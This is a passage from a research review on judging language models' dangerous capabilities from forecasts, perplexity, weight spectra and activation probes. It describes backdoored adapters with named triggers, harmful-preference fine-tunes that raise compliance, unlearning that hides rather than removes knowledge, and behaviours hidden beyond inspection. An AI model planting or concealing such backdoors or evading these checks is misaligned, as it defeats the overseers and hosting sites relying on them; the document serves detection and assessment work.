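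For most of these experiments, the researchers chose a harmful sentence in advance and calculated the probability that the model would produce it, instead of having the model write a response. This takes little compute, because it needs only a single forward pass, and it generates no new hazardous text, but it doesn't count other responses that would give the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 real responses to each query. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

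The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of query after release as in the test. This is reasonable for ordinary users of an established product, and Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past traffic or a small trial. It is a poor assumption for attackers, who change their approach when something fails. Jones and colleagues also never extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand, whereas a popular model may receive billions of queries.

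### What the forecasts are fitted to

Zhang and colleagues' boundary can be used to judge a model from its compute alone only because thousands of people had already post-trained models and evaluators had run those models on the tests. The boundary therefore summarises a huge amount of elicitation by other people. Nobody has done anything comparable for dangerous tasks, so an assessor who wanted a boundary for pathogen advice would have to collect the scores first. Choosing carefully which models to test could reduce that work. Zhang and colleagues did this and recovered nearly the same boundary with about 20 per cent of the testing effort, and with as little as 5 per cent on two of the tests.

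A forecast also carries over any weakness in the original elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with Pimpale and colleagues' simple software, and 62.2 per cent with the best published system that used the model. That difference explains much of the gap between their low and high forecasts for 2026. If evaluators had tested only models that refused, every score would be close to zero, and the trend would predict the same for the next model.

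Eliciting capabilities from weaker models instead still has advantages. A small model is less likely to escape from its test environment or produce an attack that works, and evaluators can often reuse scores they already have. A developer can also act on a forecast before it builds the stronger model. Similarly, Anthropic based a safety decision in November 2026 partly on what it expected from future models.

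The safest models to test are usually the least informative. A model too weak to threaten anyone will tend to fail completely at a realistic attack, and scores of zero don't show a trend. Scores become more useful as models get closer to succeeding, but testing also becomes more dangerous. For illegal images, testing even a weak model is unsafe, because its output may be just as illegal as a strong model's.

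### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

An evaluator can measure a model's loss without setting the model any task. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its own models along with the proposal, measured on internal code that it keeps out of its training data.

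According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Eight days after the post, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

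Perplexity has one clear advantage over the compute thresholds now in law, because better training methods lower it even when compute stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who for this reason thought perplexity was much better than compute alone, but was unsure that it is the right measure.

OpenAI's figures also show that a forecast by date can fail badly, even for loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A drop from 0.80 to 0.76 would have taken nearly two years at the old rate, but takes about three months at the new one. A scaling law relates loss to compute and data for a fixed training method, so it doesn't predict when someone will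 find a better one.

Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and several objections. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own code, so their scales can't be compared. Kaplan also pointed to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference comes from training after pretraining, in which o1 learned to reason at length.

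Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026) adds that Kaplan thought companies could game the measure, and that Anthropic would prefer to compare several measures at once. Pachocki had similarly complained that ordinary benchmarks are open to interpretation and easier to game.

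Kaplan's example of GPT-4o and o1 is hard to answer. It fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that post-training matters most for reasoning, and OpenAI accepts that written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. Companies could solve the problem of different scales by agreeing on a common text, but Lourie and colleagues found in 2025 that switching from web pages to code could reverse a comparison. The rule that equal loss means equal capability also requires the same pretraining data, which rival companies do not share.

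Loss on code is a narrow measure of dangerous capabilities. It might track hacking ability fairly well, but a developer could remove every paper on pathogens from the training data without changing it much. Loss could still help decide when to test, for instance by triggering a new round of tests whenever a new model's loss falls by a set amount.

It can't replace those tests, because a loss of 0.76 means little until someone tests what a model at that level can do. OpenAI gave its models mathematics problems and found that this level brought new results. To justify a safety limit at 0.70, developers would need similar evidence about hacking and biology from models close to that level.

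## What can be read from the weights without running the model?

Measuring perplexity requires running the model on text, but an assessor who has the weights can do calculations on them without running the model at all. The model then can't escape from a test, and the assessor needs no hazardous questions or answers. Such calculations could also help hosting sites, which receive far more adapters than they could test by hand.

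### Singular values and the spectrum

Most of a language model's weights are stored in large tables called matrices. A matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and it stretches some inputs more than others. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The stretching factors, 3 and 1, are the matrix's singular values, and the directions they belong to are its singular vectors. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 4,096 singular values. The whole list, from largest to smallest, is its spectrum.

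Before training, the weights are random and the singular values fall within a fairly narrow range. Training strengthens the directions that help the model predict text, so some singular values grow much larger than the rest and their distribution develops a heavy tail. According to a theory called heavy-tailed self-regularisation, the shape of this tail reflects how well training went.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, reduce each matrix to one number that describes its tail. They square the singular values, sort the *n* results from smallest (λ₁) to largest (λₙ), and calculate

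α = 1 + k / [ln(λₙ / λₙ₋ₖ) + ln(λₙ₋₁ / λₙ₋ₖ) + … + ln(λₙ₋ₖ₊₁ / λₙ₋ₖ)], with k = n/2

The formula compares each value in the upper half with the value just below that half. If the squared values are 1, 2, 4 and 8, the reference value is 2, the logarithms of the ratios add up to ln 2 + ln 4 = 2.08, and α is 1 + 2/2.08, or about 1.96. A heavier tail gives a lower α: if the squared values are 1, 2, 8 and 64, the sum is 4.85 and α falls to about 1.41. Multiplying every weight by ten would not change α, because the formula uses only the ratios between values.

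A standard language model has seven such matrices in each layer, so a model with 32 layers gets 7 × 32 = 224 exponents, which together form its spectral signature. To compare two models, the researchers rank the layers of each model by α, separately for each of the seven types of matrix, and measure how closely the two rankings match. They then average the seven rank correlations, which gives a score of 1 for identical models.

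### Borrowing a score from similar models

The signature does not directly measure how good a model is, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues predict a model's test score by averaging the scores of the three known models with the most similar signatures. They weight each score by roughly 1/(1 − similarity), so closer matches count more. Suppose the three neighbours have similarities of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.90 and scores of 60, 54 and 48. Their weights are 50, 25 and 10, and the prediction is 4,830/85, or about 56.8.

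They tried this on 499 open models with between 19 million and 70 billion parameters. In each of 100 trials, they used 249 randomly chosen models as the reference set and predicted the scores of the other 250. They compared the results with those of EmbedLLM, a method that runs each model on a set of prompts and predicts scores from the activations.

| Test | Average error from weights | Average error from activations |
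|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1.95 points | 3.14 points |
| ARC (science questions) | 2.27 points | 1.61 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 2.99 points | 1.96 points |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 3.25 points | 3.50 points |

MMLU scores in the collection ranged from 23 to about 71, so an error of 1.95 points is small. The arithmetic also took under six minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with about 44 minutes for the activation method.

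These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the study split the models at random. Public collections contain many fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. If 20 of the 499 models descend from one base, a random half of the collection will almost always include several of them. A test model's nearest neighbours are then likely to come from its own family, and models in the same family often have similar scores. In a separate experiment, the signature matched 126 of 128 models to the right base model out of eight, so the method may have learned to recognise families and copy their scores. A harder test would keep whole families out of the reference set, but the study doesn't report one.

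The paper does report a partial check. For fine-tuned models that had gained more than 5 points over their base, it tested whether the predictions followed the gains. Across two model families and four tests, the predicted and true rankings agreed significantly in every case except MMLU in the Llama 2 family. So the signature carries some information about differences between related models, but this check doesn't show how well it would work on an unseen family.

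The study's comparisons leave out parameter count, another predictor that takes little compute. Larger models usually score higher, and the models in the collection range from 19 million to 70 billion parameters, so size could explain much of the variation in scores. A signature also contains one set of exponents per layer, so its length alone is a clue to the model's size.

*Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (Bae, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) did make this comparison, for a different outcome. It used weight statistics to predict how well 116 models cope with data unlike their training data. A single statistic applied to all the models had a correlation of only 0.245 with the outcome, partly because a value that went with robustness in one architecture went with fragility in another. Choosing the best statistic for each of 15 groups of models raised the average correlation to 0.824. The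 average for parameter count was 0.686, and it predicted the outcome at least as well as the chosen statistic in six of the groups. Some groups had only five models, so a statistic could easily have come out best by chance.

A more basic limitation is that the signature hardly changes after pretraining. Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, a post-trained version of it, have almost identical spectra, with α around 2.85 in both. Three models that had gone through reinforcement learning kept a similarity of 0.99 to their originals. Even random noise with the same spread as the weights lowered the similarity only to about 0.98. Zhang, Liu and colleagues present this stability as a strength because it helps with another of their aims, tracing where a model came from.

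The signature often changes little when a model is trained further, which is a serious weakness for assessing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's extra training took gpt-oss from 0.0 to above the expert baseline on one set of biology questions. Nobody has published that version's signature, but if it moved as little as those of other further-trained models, a prediction based on models with similar signatures would have missed the change. The signature is more useful for a file of unknown origin, where it can suggest a base model and a rough level of general knowledge. It adds little if the developer has already declared the base model and size.

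### What fine-tuning changed

An assessor who has both a fine-tuned model and its base can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights and study the difference. A LoRA adapter already provides this difference as the product *BA* of two thin matrices. An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 non-zero singular values for each weight matrix it changes, so its spectrum is easy to analyse.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested whether such a spectrum reveals what somebody trained an adapter to do. Paul fixed the hypotheses and the criteria for success before making 38 adapters for one model with 3 billion parameters:

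- ten healthy adapters, fine-tuned on good answers
- eight trained to prefer harmful answers, and six trained to prefer unhelpful ones
- ten built by writing a steering direction straight into the weights, with no training
- four left over from an earlier trial, which the main analyses did not use

Paul made the harmful and unhelpful adapters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. He swapped the preferences, so training favoured the answers originally marked as worse. A classifier then used the size of each adapter's weight changes, the shape of their spectrum, and how closely their main directions matched those of an average healthy adapter.

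The detector separated healthy adapters from altered ones with an AUROC of 1.00, and harmful adapters from unhelpful ones with the same score. Both scores come from very small samples. The second comparison used five test adapters. If they were split three to two, a detector that scored them at random would still get a perfect result one time in ten.

Training method also confounds the comparison with healthy adapters. All the healthy adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning and all the harmful and unhelpful ones from DPO, so the classifier could have scored perfectly just by recognising DPO. The experiment had no harmless DPO adapters to test for this. The comparison between harmful and unhelpful adapters avoids the problem because both groups were trained with DPO and differed only in the data.

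A classifier trained on healthy and DPO adapters failed completely on steered adapters, which were made by a different method. It gave every steered adapter a lower suspicion score than every DPO adapter, for an AUROC of 0.00. This shows that a detector can be confidently wrong about something unlike its training examples. It doesn't prove that a working attack made by another method would look healthy, because the steered adapters were broken and produced only incoherent text.

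Paul also ran the adapted models on 330 harmful requests. Models with harmful adapters complied with 26.6 per cent on average, and those with healthy adapters complied with 11.2 per cent. Across 24 adapters, the correlation between the classifier's suspicion score and the compliance rate was 0.72. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between two clusters, since nearly all the healthy adapters scored around 0.001 and nearly all the DPO adapters around 0.999. The classifier scored the unhelpful adapters just as high, although their compliance rate was only 15.3 per cent. The training made the model more willing to answer, which is a change in propensity, and the experiment did not test whether the model had learned anything hazardous.

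*svd on weight differences for model auditing* reports the same dependence on training method. Its method for auditing fine-tuned models keeps only the largest singular direction of each weight difference. It succeeded in 85 to 98 per cent of attempts on models that had learned a hidden behaviour from synthetic documents, but in 18 to 38 per cent on models that had learned from transcripts, which is close to the baseline.

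### Finding backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Testing is a poor way to find one, because the tester would have to guess the trigger. The weights contain the backdoor even when the trigger is absent, so looking for backdoors is the most natural use of weight inspection.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained adapters to print a fixed message when the input contained the token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:". A rule this simple tends to concentrate an adapter's effect in one direction, which can be measured by the largest singular value's share of the total. That share is 80 per cent if the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, but 40 per cent if they are 4, 3 and 3. The researchers combined this share with four other statistics for each of four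 matrices, which gave 20 numbers per adapter, and trained a classifier on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters. They did this for three model families, and in each the classifier correctly labelled all 50 harmless and all 50 backdoored adapters in the test set.

That is a strong result on the backdoors they built, but weak evidence that the detector could screen a hosting site. A detector with a false positive rate of 6 per cent would still pass 50 harmless adapters without a false alarm about one time in 22, and a hosting site would need a far lower rate. Each model family also needed its own labelled examples, and the most informative statistic differed between families. The signal was much weaker when the adapter sat in an early layer. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector and so doesn't try to spread the change more evenly.

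*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a method that uses no labelled backdoors. A script compares a fine-tuned model with its base and prints a one-page list of the tokens the change affects most. A language model reads the page and a brief describing what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The brief matters because a supplier may have good reason to make a small, targeted change.

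The main backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address by replacing the ending ".test" with ".invalid". A row on the page for one such model shows that the update makes "invalid" more likely where the model would write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this. The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, describing the change correctly each time, and 7 of 320 clean ones. When told in the brief that the new address was intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47.

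Other backdoors were harder to detect. The reader detected a look-alike address in 11 of 16 models and a one-character change in none of 12. It also missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues may have achieved a perfect score because they had labelled examples, though the two studies also used different models and attacks.

Bulut then tried a method that takes little compute but does run the model. Bulut gave the base and fine-tuned models six ordinary tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that had become more likely after fine-tuning. Using that list, the same reader flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Nothing dangerous happened in those runs, so an assessor who can safely run a model on harmless text gains little by refusing to, at least for backdoors like these.

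Finding the trigger is harder than noticing that something is wrong, but specialised tools can do it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that runs only the trusted base model, once, and can often pick out one of the trigger's tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trains a language model to read raw weights without a base model for comparison. The model was trained only on harmless faults, but it detected backdoors with an AUROC of 0.93 for one type of attack and 0.81 for a more varied set, which included some designed to evade detection.

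### AI agents as readers of weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could identify the game a small network had learned to play from that network's weights. If general-purpose models can do this reliably, an assessor might not need a special detector for each kind of change.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set AI agents 42 tasks with networks of between 2,000 and 7 billion parameters. The agents could analyse the weights with ordinary numerical software, but on the reading tasks they could not make a single forward pass. The benchmark enforces this by tracing what each agent does with the weights, because permitted analysis can take more arithmetic than running the network would. The score for each task is

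score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit size) × (1 − 0.1 × compute used)

where every term lies between 0 and 1. An agent that fully repairs a network but lowers its general performance by 10 per cent gets at most 0.80. Reading tasks involve no edits, so the score there is close to plain accuracy.

| Track (number of tasks) | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
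|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights (10) | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.470 | 0.928 |
| Repairing networks (13) | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.187 | 0.571 (9 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits (5) | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.181 | 0.260 |
| Writing networks from scratch (6) | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.863 |
| Compressing networks (8) | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.220 |

All of these are lower bounds, because the benchmark gives zero to any run its audit flags until a person reviews it, and nobody had reviewed any of the flagged runs. This affected 11 of Opus 5.5's 77 runs. Each agent also had only one or two attempts at each task.

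GPT-6.1-sol's score of 0.928 for reading weights is impressive, but the tasks are modest. They include naming the environment a small network learned in, locating the parts of a language model that copy earlier text, and using a weight difference to work out which concept a round of fine-tuning taught. The last is the closest to a safety assessment, but none involves determining whether a large model can do something dangerous.

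Other tests suggest that the agents understand less than their answers imply. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that Astra and Opus 5.5 could name the game for every network in the original experiment. But much of the information came from the first layer, which records where objects appear on the board, and a person can see the same thing in a simple heatmap. On three new games, Astra worked out the layout but mostly missed how the game worked.

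Astra also audited models using plain-text weights and no code. It correctly identified a small language model poisoned during its original training in all 10 runs. When the poisoning came later, it succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. It also spotted 23 of 32 malicious adapters. It could not name the trigger or describe the hidden behaviour in any of these cases.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and found that it gave familiar answers where it lacked information. One network classified satellite photographs by land type with 99.57 per cent accuracy. Opus 5.5 misidentified it as an animal classifier and labelled the output for trees "frog". Ahmed also reordered the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles. Opus 5.5 correctly found the group of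 outputs that belonged together, but named them in the usual CIFAR-10 order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong.

Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and the model had no calculator. The results are still a warning for anyone who might ask an agent whether a set of weights contains knowledge of pathogens, because the agent could notice a real pattern and then interpret it as what it expected to find. Comparing a network with a clean counterpart helps, but assessors rarely have one. In Bulut's earlier experiments, a frontier model that saw a backdoored and a clean network side by side chose correctly in all 17 pairs. When it judged each network alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones.

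### Blocked or missing?

The Claude models scored about 0.5 at recognising impossible edits, essentially what guessing would get. This track is small, but it comes closest to the problem of judging whether a low score is reassuring.

A model can fail at a task because it never learned the skill or because something prevents it from using the skill. The MIT researchers reported that Astra edited 131,072 of a small language model's 0.8 billion weights, about 0.016 per cent, and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. A change this small can hardly have taught the model mathematics. According to Goworek and colleagues, the gain came from stopping the model from looping, and it is much smaller under other settings for generating text. Much of the ability was therefore already in the model, but the looping had blocked it.

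Suppose two open-weight models both score 8 per cent on a test of hazardous biology. The first has the ability but it is blocked, so anyone who downloads the model may be able to restore the ability with a small edit or a few training examples. The second was not trained on the material, and an attacker would need a large amount of good training data to teach it. The score supports an inability claim only for the second model. If an assessor could tell from the weights which model has the blocked ability, they would not have to train either one on hazardous material to find out.

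WeightBench tests this indirectly. It mixes difficult but possible edits with edits that would need knowledge the model never had, and the agent has to refuse the impossible ones. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus all scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on every task, so the larger models had no advantage. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.260 and DeepSeek scored 0.181, but these scores may partly reflect flagged or unfinished runs, which count as zero, so they don't show that either model did worse than guessing. Five tasks are too few to prove that the problem is beyond current agents, but the results are reason enough not to accept an agent's claim, based on the weights alone, that an ability is missing.

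The problem gets easier when the assessor has a copy of the model from before the block. *Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan, shows that the largest singular vectors of the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning correspond to behaviours that fine-tuning introduced. In models that had undergone unlearning (training meant to erase a topic), the researchers used these vectors to detect when a model was working on the erased topic, with up to 95.42 per cent accuracy. They could also steer a model into recovering some of the information, so the training had blocked at least part of the knowledge instead of removing it. However, their monitoring reads activations, which requires running the model.

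### From a weight file to a dangerous skill

A hosting site might want to know whether a fine-tuned language model, uploaded without a description, could coach a novice through growing a pathogen. The spectral signature would probably identify the base model, which would give a rough score for general knowledge. Subtracting the base model's weights would show how much the fine-tuning changed and where. If the site had examples of similar models, a classifier might recognise the kind of training. An agent might find a group of biological terms among the affected tokens. But all of this evidence could come from a model trained to help students with microbiology as well as from one trained on weapons research.

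To tell them apart, the site would need a detector trained on models that have the dangerous skill and models that lack it. Someone would first have to find out which models have the skill, most likely by eliciting it. Collecting examples is more practical when the unwanted ability is narrow and many people make similar files, as with adapters that specialise image models. No study covered here has built such a collection for advice on pathogens or attacks on software, or predicted either skill from a language model's weights.

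Even with a larger collection, inspection could still miss some models. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can provably hide some behaviours in a network so that no efficient inspection will find them. Ordinary developers are not trying to defeat an inspection, so this matters most for files from unknown sources. A suspicious spectrum is a good reason to test such a file more closely, but the file still needs testing if its spectrum looks normal.

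## What do a model's internal activations show before it answers?

An assessor can send a model a question about a pathogen, record its activations as it processes the question, and stop it before it writes a word. The activations may show how much the model knows or what it is about to do.

### Training and testing a probe

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe called KEEN to predict how much a model knows about a subject from the subject's name alone. The models are old, and the largest has 13 billion parameters, but KEEN is a clear example of how to build a probe:

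1. Collect labels. The researchers took 3,472 subjects, such as Napoleon and the Empire State Building, and wrote about five factual questions on each. They scored the model's answers, which gave the share it got right for each subject.
2. Record activations. They ran the model on the words "This document describes", followed by the name. They took the activations at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers about three-quarters of the way through the model, rescaled them and averaged them into one list of numbers, *z*.
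3. Fit the probe. Its prediction is σ(θ·*z*), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and θ is a list of multipliers. The researchers adjusted θ to make the squared difference between predicted and actual scores as small as possible.
4. Test it on new subjects. They used 65 per cent of the subjects for training, 15 per cent for development and 20 per cent for the final test. If Napoleon had appeared in both training and test, the probe could have done well by memorising his score.

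One of the models, Pythia 12B, answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly. A perfect probe would give a θ·*z* of about 0.69, because σ(0.69) is about 0.67, or 8/12.

On the test subjects, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. Predictions based on how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page correlated at only 0.25 to 0.32, so KEEN's predictions reflected more than how famous a subject was. Two models also wrote short biographies, and probes trained for that task predicted the share of correct claims with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. Fine-tuning a model on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects raised its KEEN scores for those subjects. This sensitivity is useful because further training barely changes the spectral signature of a model's weights.

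A correlation of 0.64 leaves about 59 per cent of the variation between subjects unexplained. KEEN can be used without generating text, but to train it, the researchers had to ask the model thousands of questions and mark the answers. An assessor could train the probe on harmless subjects and then apply it to the name of a pathogen, but would have to assume that the pattern it learned also holds for pathogens. Even an accurate result would show only that the model knows facts about the pathogen, not that it could coach a novice through growing it.

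### Predicting what the model will do

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes to predict a model's answer from its activations before it began responding. They recorded activations from the 18th of 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt, then let the model reason in writing and answer.

The probes were unreliable on some tests, so the researchers added a confidence cut-off. They set it at the lowest confidence above which at least 90 per cent of a probe's predictions on separate validation questions were right. If a new prediction fell below the cut-off, they discarded it and let the model write its response. Across eight sets of multiple-choice questions, an average of 37 per cent of the probes' predictions on the test questions met the cut-off.

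The same method could predict refusals. The researchers told the model to refuse malicious requests, then gave it a mixture of malicious and harmless ones. The probe made a confident prediction for over 83 per cent of the requests and was right more than 90 per cent of the time. It often needed fewer than a thousand training examples.

However, the probes failed to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. This is a serious gap for a capability assessor, who has to establish whether the model's answer would be correct if it gave one. KEEN may have done better at a similar task because it predicted an average over several questions about a subject, which is easier than judging a single answer. The probes were also somewhat less accurate when the model went on to write a longer response, and many dangerous tasks need long responses.

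### Dangerous words behind a refusal

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked at activations for a difference between models that refuse harmful requests equally reliably. An assessor could instead fine-tune two such models on harmful examples to see which one starts complying first, but this would create two harmful models.

The researchers made two versions of each of three Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one version only on safe responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained the other on harmful responses to the same prompts, then gave it the same safety training. They repeated this three times for each size. After training, both versions complied with fewer than 0.5 per cent of 320 harmful requests on average, so an ordinary refusal test could not distinguish them.

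To read the activations as words, the researchers used a tool called a Jacobian lens. A simpler tool, the logit lens, takes activations *h* from a middle layer and multiplies them by *U*, the matrix that normally turns the model's final activations into a score for every token. This can give misleading results because middle layers may store information in a different form. The Jacobian lens first converts the activations:

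scores = U × norm(J × h)

The matrix *J* records how small changes in that layer's activations affect the final layer's, averaged over ordinary text. "Norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The scores rank every token by how strongly the activations push the model towards writing it.

They ran both versions on 800 harmful prompts, 100 for each of eight types of harm. For each prompt, they read the activations at the first token of the response and again a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. They therefore took the readings while the model was writing its refusal, not before it answered. At each point, they listed the 20 highest-ranked tokens in every layer between 45 and 90 per cent of the model's depth.

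Another language model judged whether each token was a concrete concept relevant to the prompt, and then what role it played, without knowing which version the token came from. The researchers counted only harmful goals and means of achieving them, not words that merely marked something as dangerous or expressed a safety measure.

| Model | Extra dangerous words per list of 20 after earlier harmful training | Compliance after 200 new harmful examples: safety training only | Compliance after 200 new harmful examples: earlier harmful training |
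|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.072 | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| 4 billion | 0.106 | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| 7 billion | 0.066 | 43.3% | 47.3% |

The largest average gap, 0.106, is about one extra dangerous word in every nine or ten lists. The direction of the gap varied by type of harm. In the largest model, the version with earlier harmful training had fewer dangerous words than the other for cyberattacks and identity-based abuse.

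The measured size of the gap also depends heavily on the lens. In the run the researchers used for their checks, the gap in the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.121 with a separate lens fitted to each version, 0.052 with the logit lens, and 0.302 with one lens fitted to the original model and applied to both versions. All three show a gap in this model, but the logit lens showed none in the smallest model. Better lenses may help to resolve these differences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions add a lot of noise to the average used to calculate *J*. Their improved version mostly discards the activations that give poor readouts.

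Part of the gap could come from the refusals, since each version wrote its own. A model partway through a sentence about refusing to help with fraud will probably have words about fraud in its activations. The human checks don't resolve this. Annotators confirmed 107 of 110 words that the judge had called concrete hazards, but did not check whether the judge had correctly separated harmful means from recognition of danger.

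The response to new harmful training is easier to interpret. The two versions differed most clearly in the 4-billion-parameter model, where the one with earlier harmful training complied about 12 percentage points more often after 200 examples, but they were level by 800. In the largest model, the gap after 200 examples was 4 points, less than the 7 or 8 points by which results for the same version typically varied between runs. The new training also drew on the same 1,000 examples as the earlier harmful training, so one version was partly relearning answers it had already seen.

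An internal reading would be most useful if it predicted which model would give way faster. The three model sizes rank in the same order on both measures, but that would happen by chance one time in six. Yang and colleagues set aside 400 more prompts to test the link within each type of harm but don't report the result.

Even a much larger gap would not demonstrate a dangerous capability. In one example, the word "credentials" appeared in 1 of the 72 lists for a request about unauthorised access, and the model used the word in a harmful answer after further training. But any model that can interpret a question about breaking into an account should associate it with credentials, even if it lacks the knowledge to break in. The researchers measured whether the models complied but did not test whether their instructions would have worked.

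DANGERLENS also needs a baseline. Yang and colleagues could tell that a count was high because they had another version of the same model with a known history. An assessor who receives a single model has no such version to compare it with, and the experiment gives little indication of what count is normal for a model of another family or size.

### Information a model has but does not use

A probe may also find information that the model does not use. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, for example, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add binary numbers. They used probes to look for the next digit of the first number and the digit carried over from the previous column, both of which the calculation needs. They then removed each from the activations.

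In a model that added 16-digit numbers, removing the carried digit raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03. Removing the first number's digit made no difference, although a probe could read it. In a model that added 32-digit numbers, removing the first number's digit raised the loss to 0.79. The probe result alone would not have shown which model depended on that digit.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes several controls for the risk that a probe works out the answer by itself instead of reading it from the activations. Researchers can train the same kind of probe on random labels. If accuracy is 92 per cent with the real labels and 90 per cent with the random ones, the probe is probably powerful enough to fit almost anything. If accuracy with the random labels is only 55 per cent,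 the activations probably do contain the information. Researchers can also run the probe on an untrained copy of the model with random weights, and they can keep the probe too simple to work out the answer.

These controls test whether the information is really in the activations. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens. If *w* is the probe's list of multipliers, they can remove the information with

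h′ = h − [(h·w) / (w·w)] × w

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 1), then *h′* is (−0.5, 0.5). The probe's weighted sum falls from 7 to 0, so the probe can no longer extract any information from it. If the model then does worse at the task, it was probably using that information, provided the edit didn't damage anything else. If the model does just as well, it may not have been using the information, or there may have been a second copy elsewhere.

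Another method, activation patching, copies part of the activations from one run into another. Suppose a probe seems to show where a model represents that a request is harmful. If copying that part from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless one makes the model refuse, the model does use that representation.

A detector can work well without showing what causes the behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite work on models in which researchers had planted backdoors. A probe built from pairs of prompts as simple as "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered yes or no, identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC of over 0.99. The researchers attributed this to an unusually large difference between the model's activations with and without the trigger, so behaviour that wasn't deliberately planted could be much harder to detect.

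For an inability claim, though, hazardous knowledge matters even if the model isn't using it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the unlearning methods it tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. But a probe that finds nothing is poor evidence that the knowledge is absent, since the model may store it in another form. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes for early detection and to decide what to test next, but advise against judging a model's safety from their results.

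### Signs of a skill before it appears

Scores from weaker models may give no warning of a skill that appears suddenly. If the parts of the skill form earlier, a probe might find them while test scores are still close to zero.

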